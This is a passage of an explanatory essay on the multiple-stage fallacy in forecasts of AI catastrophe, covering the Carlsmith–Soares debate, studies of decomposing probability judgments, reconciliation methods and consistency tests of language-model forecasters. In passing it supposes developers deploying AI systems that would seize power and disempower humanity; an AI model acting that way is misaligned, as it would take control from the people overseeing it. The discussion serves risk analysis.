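Yudkowsky's other example was an estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman, who made the estimate, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that its probabilities were conditional and that there was only one main path to success, so it had left out little. Kaufman admitted that imagining a string of surprises is hard, and that an early version had included too many categories of "other" failures, to which it gave a combined 75% chance.

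Kaufman defends the method more generally by pointing to businesses, which often estimate what share of people will complete each step towards a purchase and then multiply the shares. Kaufman thinks this works better than guessing the overall rate. But a business can usually measure how many people complete a step and correct a bad estimate, whereas nobody has comparable records for the stages of an AI catastrophe.

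### Carlsmith's caveats and his critics

Carlsmith raises most of these worries himself, including people's reluctance to give any premise a very high probability. He also calls his overall estimate a lower bound, since researchers might, for example, build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity even without strong incentives. But he adds that a short argument, or a direct forecast of the conclusion, can hide how many separate things have to happen.

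In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares doesn't think these caveats go far enough. People who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with an overall probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between those figures, close to their geometric mean, and Soares suspects that the 5% mostly reflects the method.

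Carlsmith's answers only partly fit this suspicion. The geometric mean of his probabilities is 61% in the six-stage version and 36% in the three-stage version. If he had habitually given middling answers, the averages would have been similar and the three-stage total would have been much higher than the six-stage total. However, he had tried to make his answers consistent, so the matching totals are not an independent check. Soares also tried both versions, getting a total of 77% with three stages and guessing that six stages would give a lower one. The six-stage total was 69%, which Soares took as a sign of not having fully escaped the fallacy either.

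Soares recommends raising the later conditional probabilities until splitting the argument further would no longer lower the total. He reasons that a world which has already passed several surprising stages probably contains some force that drives all of them. In replies published with Soares's comments, Carlsmith agrees and considers raising his probability for disempowerment, because a world that has suffered a trillion dollars of damage may be closer to losing control than he had assumed. Raising it from 40% to 60%, for instance, would increase his total from 5.1% to 7.7%.

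Carlsmith thinks a good argument should make any such force a premise of its own, as a panel can do with a common cause. His candidates include fast AI progress, incompetent institutions, and Yudkowsky being right about AI in general. The last concerns whom to believe, so it is a reason to keep each member's answers together. Carlsmith sees little connection in the world itself between how soon the systems arrive and how hard they are to align.

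He also thinks a long list of stages is sometimes appropriate. A forecaster should multiply several small probabilities to estimate, for example, the chance that someone who recently won the lottery will be struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark. He regards three stages as close to the minimum for AI risk, since people must build the systems, alignment must be a real problem, and humanity must fail to solve it.

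Overlooked paths seem unlikely to account for much of the disagreement. Carlsmith doubts that more than half of the probability of a power-seeking catastrophe comes from cases where one of his premises is false. If half did, his 5% would rise to 10%, still far below Soares's 77%. Most of the gap has to come from their estimates for the individual stages.

Another of the nine reviewers, whose own stage estimates multiply to 30%, worries that the questions lead people to think about whether a particular AI system would seize power. Safety requires that no developer deploys such a system. If twenty developers each had an independent 10% chance of deploying one, the chance that at least one would do so would be 88%. A respondent who pictures one typical developer could easily give a figure much closer to 10%. The reviewer therefore suggests also asking how humanity could reach a stable, safe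 state. Carlsmith replied that this would bring in many risks outside his subject, including deliberate misuse of AI, but agreed that the need to stop every such deployment deserved more emphasis.

### Making survival the long list

The same reluctance to give extreme figures can make a catastrophe look likely if the list describes what has to go right. Suppose humanity will survive only if six safeguards all work, and someone gives each an 85% chance, assuming the earlier ones have worked. The chance that all six work is 38%, so the chance of catastrophe is 62%. If the same person instead lists six steps towards catastrophe and gives each 85%, the chance of catastrophe is 38%.

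In a shorter example from Soares, survival requires at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves only a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares doesn't endorse these numbers, but uses them to show how much the estimate depends on which outcome is assumed to require many conditions.

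Carlsmith's main reply is that survival may not require all three conditions. People might solve an easy alignment problem in less than twenty years, or without an especially competent research culture. If survival is certain when all three conditions hold and has a 30% chance otherwise, the overall chance of survival is 22.5% + 0.3 × 77.5%, or about 46%, roughly double the original figure. An incomplete list of requirements for catastrophe distorts the total in the same way.

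Carlsmith had tried a positive version in his appendix, asking for the probability that each premise is false. This gives about a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe, matching his original 5% estimate that it would happen. The reversed wording can reveal whether someone gives low probabilities to alarming statements merely because they sound alarming. But it doesn't address Soares's objection, because catastrophe still requires all six premises to be true.

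Soares recommends writing a separate list of steps for each outcome and reconciling the two. Someone who gives 85% to each of six steps towards catastrophe and each of six steps towards survival has assigned 38% to each outcome. That leaves 25% unaccounted for, so at least one list must omit a path or contain estimates that are too low. With 50% at every step, each outcome would get 1.6%, leaving almost 97% unaccounted for. Comparing the totals reveals an error that wouldn't be visible from one list, although it doesn't show which list is wrong.

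### Changing the route does not remove the bias

If members multiply their stage estimates to reach a conclusion, errors in those estimates carry over into it. If every member of a panel gives 85% at each of six stages when the right answer is 95%, pooling the stages gives 38%, and so does pooling the members' products. Conclusion-based aggregation avoids this error only if members judge the whole directly and are willing to let that judgment differ from the product.

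Among the nine reviewers, Kokotajlo clearly did this, giving an overall estimate of 65% when his stages multiplied to 44%. Most of the others seem to have multiplied their stages. The panel's conclusion-based figure of 11.2% avoids mixing different people's answers, but it still reflects any shared tendency to underestimate the probabilities of the stages.

Direct judgments of the whole can also be biased, so they are not a neutral standard. In the best-known demonstration, people read a description of a woman called Linda, and many think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. According to *Subjective probability is modulated by emotions*, people typically overestimate the probability that several events will all happen.

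In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) tested two ways to correct people's tendency to overestimate the probability that several events all occur. More experience with the individual events made people's estimates for combinations track the true probabilities better, but the estimates remained too high. Memory aids showing the probabilities of the individual events reduced the overestimation.

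One explanation is that people take something like a weighted average of the separate probabilities instead of multiplying them. The probability that several events all happen can't exceed the smallest of their separate probabilities, but an average can't fall below it. For two independent events at 60% and 50%, an equally weighted average gives 55%, but the right answer is 30%. With six stages at 85% each, averaging gives 85% instead of 38%. Someone who judged a long argument this way would badly overestimate the probability of its conclusion, though people who judge AI risk directly may not think about the stages at all.

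Errors also occur with real, one-off events. In an experiment in *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, 39 people estimated the chance of each of two events and the chance of both happening. On 56% of the trials, their three answers were mathematically inconsistent, and every participant gave inconsistent answers at least once. The rate was 62% when they estimated the chance of both first and 51% when they estimated it last. A panel that wants a fresh judgment of the whole should therefore probably ask for it before the stages, even though asking afterwards would make the answers look more consistent.

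The superforecasters' direct answer was 1%, about five times the product of their stage medians. Their stage answers may have been too low, their direct answer too high, or both. Knowing whether stage-by-stage or direct estimates are usually more accurate would help in choosing between these explanations.

### Experiments on breaking a judgment into parts

Whether breaking a question into parts reduces error depends partly on how the parts combine. In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) mathematically modeled the random error in an estimate built from parts. The size of this error depends on the characteristics of the separate judgments, so breaking up a question can reduce the error or increase it.

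When estimates for six stages are multiplied, independent errors partly cancel. If each error is typically 10% of the right figure, the product will typically be wrong by about 25%. If all six estimates are 10% too low, the product is 47% too low. The chapter *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* also warns that multiplied estimates are especially sensitive to errors in the same direction.

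Some of the best evidence for decomposition concerns estimates that are averaged. The method in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) estimates the probability of one event from its probabilities with and without a second event. Suppose someone thinks a supplier has a 50% chance of being late, and that a project has an 80% chance of finishing on time if the supplier is punctual and a 40% chance if the supplier is late. Their estimate that the project will finish on time is then the average, 60%.

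Graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions across two experiments, both directly and by this method, and repeated the questionnaire to show how stable their answers were. The calculated answers were more stable and more accurate, probably because combining several judgments reduces random error and because the results are less extreme than people's direct answers. Neither benefit clearly applies to a staged argument, because multiplying more probabilities together makes the result more extreme.

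*The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability* (Wright, Saunders and Ayton, 1988) reports a closer test. In it, 36 people forecast real events, and their direct forecasts of compound events were compared with forecasts calculated from separate and conditional probabilities. The calculated forecasts were no better calibrated, meaning that their probabilities were no closer to how often the events happened, and no better at separating events that happened from those that didn't. The participants were untrained, so the result may not apply to experienced forecasters, but it doesn't support the idea that multiplying stages is generally more accurate.

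Research on estimating quantities has found larger effects in both directions. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) randomly assigned 280 people to estimate ten quantities either directly or by estimating parts and multiplying them. They scored each answer by the factor by which it was too high or too low, so a score of 1 is perfect.

| Quantity | Typical error, direct estimate | Typical error, multiplied parts |
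|---|---|---|
| US car accidents in a year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures in 1993 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 4.9 | 47 |

Estimating the parts and multiplying them improved five of the six estimates where the answer was in the millions or higher, but worsened three of the four where it was about 4,000 or less. The estimate of the number of Argentine immigrants became almost ten times less accurate because people were as uncertain about the parts as about the total, and their errors did not cancel.

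MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that people should break up a problem when the answer is both very uncertain and extreme, and when they can judge the parts more easily than the whole. They suggest that very small probabilities can also be extreme, citing the one-in-100-million chance of dying from botulism, but they didn't test any. Their advice could favour staged estimates for someone who thinks an AI catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance, but much less so for someone who expects an answer between 5% and 50%.

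The forum post *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* found almost no direct tests of multiplying probabilities to forecast yes-or-no questions. It quotes a 2006 review that reported surprisingly little research on decomposition over the previous 25 years. Several of the successes in that review involve splitting a time series into parts such as trend and seasonal variation, which is a different task.

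The post proposes a small experiment in which four forecasters would spend 20 minutes on each question, either multiplying stages or using some other method chosen at random. They could finish 70 forecasts in under six hours. The equal time matters because, as a commenter on the post points out, breaking up a question makes people think about it for longer. Without it, a staged forecast might beat a quick guess merely because it took more effort.

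### Combining the stages with a direct judgment

Since neither kind of judgment is clearly better, a panel can ask its members for both. Suppose Leo gives a 60% chance to the first stage, a 50% chance to the second if the first has happened, and a 40% chance to both happening. His figures for the stages multiply to 30%, not 40%. He could discard one of the answers, or change all three as little as possible until they agree.

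One way to measure the changes is to square them and add them up. Changing only the total, from 40% to 30%, gives 10² = 100. Raising the first stage by 3 points and the second by 4, while lowering the total by 6, gives 3² + 4² + 6² = 61. Apart from rounding, this is the smallest sum that makes the figures agree. The adjusted figures are therefore 63%, 54% and 34%, and 63% of 54% is 34%.

The result depends on how one measures the changes. The report *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* uses distances in both probability and log odds, the logarithm of an event's odds. The difference between 0.2% and 1% is large in log odds but less than one percentage point in probability. The table applies both measures to Kokotajlo's answers and to those of a hypothetical person who gave the superforecasters' median answer to every question.

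| | Product of the stages | Direct judgment | Nearest agreement, using probabilities | Nearest agreement, using log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% | 58% | 50% |
| Superforecasters' medians | 0.2% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Measuring the adjustment in probabilities leaves Kokotajlo's total closer to his direct judgment, because small increases at several stages raise the product a lot. It also raises his last stage to 100%, a figure he never gave. With the superforecasters' figures, the direct judgment has almost no effect on the result, because lowering 1% to 0.2% counts as a tiny change. Using log odds gives a compromise in both cases. This seems more sensible for rare catastrophes, since few people would regard a fivefold difference in risk as negligible.

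Consistency does guarantee a modest gain in accuracy. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and what happens, with 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower scores are better. Leo has in effect given two forecasts for the same outcome, 30% and 40%. If he replaces both with 35%, the sum of his two scores falls from 0.85 to 0.845 if the outcome happens, and from 0.25 to 0.245 if it doesn't. For the Brier score, moving inconsistent forecasts of events to the nearest consistent set always improves the total. But it can make an individual forecast worse, as when the outcome happens and Leo's original 40% would have scored better than 35%.

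Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed applying this idea to groups by finding the consistent set of probabilities nearest to all the members' answers together. Joel Predd and colleagues made the calculation practical for large panels in which people skip some questions. Guanchun Wang and colleagues also gave more weight to members whose answers needed less correction, using forecasts of the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. Christopher Karvetski and colleagues also weighted forecasters by consistency, which they measured by asking extra, related questions. Both teams found that the weighted forecasts were more accurate than a simple average.

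Weighting members by consistency can mislead in a staged estimate, because anyone who multiplies their stages and reports the product is perfectly consistent, however poor the answers are. Of the nine reviewers, Kokotajlo would lose the most weight, although his mismatch may have come from recognising the bias that critics describe. For consistency to be informative, members should judge the whole and the stages without calculating one from the other. A panel could ask for the two judgements on different days, or compare answers to related questions whose connection is less obvious.

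### Tests on language models

Researchers can easily keep such judgments separate when the forecaster is a language model by asking each question in a new conversation. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested forecasting systems built on eight models from that year. One check asked for the probability of a first event, of a second event given the first, and of both. Another did the same with three events, which resembles a short staged argument.

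Inconsistency was common. A mismatch counted as serious if it was at least as bad as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the stronger reasoning models at the time, had serious mismatches in the two-event check on 41% of question sets from forecasting sites and 66% of those based on news articles. With three events, the figures were 30% and 54%.

Systems with larger mismatches in the two-event check also tended to have worse Brier scores, with correlations of 0.92 on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on the news questions. For three events, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.75. Checks on whether at least one of two events would happen were much less informative about forecasting accuracy. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few systems and that stronger models tend to be better at both consistency and forecasting.

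When the team adjusted one model's forecasts to satisfy particular consistency checks, the forecasts improved on those checks but not on others, and they didn't reliably become more accurate. The team also notes that a forecaster could pass several of the checks by answering 50% to everything.

More recent models still have the problem. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the rule behind the project example, that an event's overall probability must equal the weighted average of its conditional probabilities. The least consistent model was about 4.5 times worse than the most consistent one. Longer reasoning was not associated with fewer persistent errors, and inconsistent answers were more likely to be wrong. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measured the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from models' forecasts of stock returns. The profit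 grew when the events had richer logical connections, and irrelevant details in the question could increase it about tenfold.

How a panel repairs a mismatch may affect its accuracy. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to repair forecasts from a system based on GPT-5.1 that could search for news. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set improved their Brier score by 2.8%. Asking another model, without special training, to make them consistent removed every inconsistency but worsened the score by 4%.

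The team then trained a smaller model to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts and revise them together. This improved the score by 9.3%, though it left some inconsistencies. Without the reasoning, the same method improved it by only 2.7%, about as much as the purely numerical adjustment. If the same holds for people, a panel would gain more by asking Leo why he gave 40% for the whole than by adjusting his numbers.

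Yuan and colleagues tested three kinds of related events: opposites, sets of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, and events where one implies another. The last kind would cover the running products of a staged argument. They did not test whether conditional probabilities multiply to the right total, so the gain from reconciling stages with a direct judgment could be larger or smaller than 9.3%.
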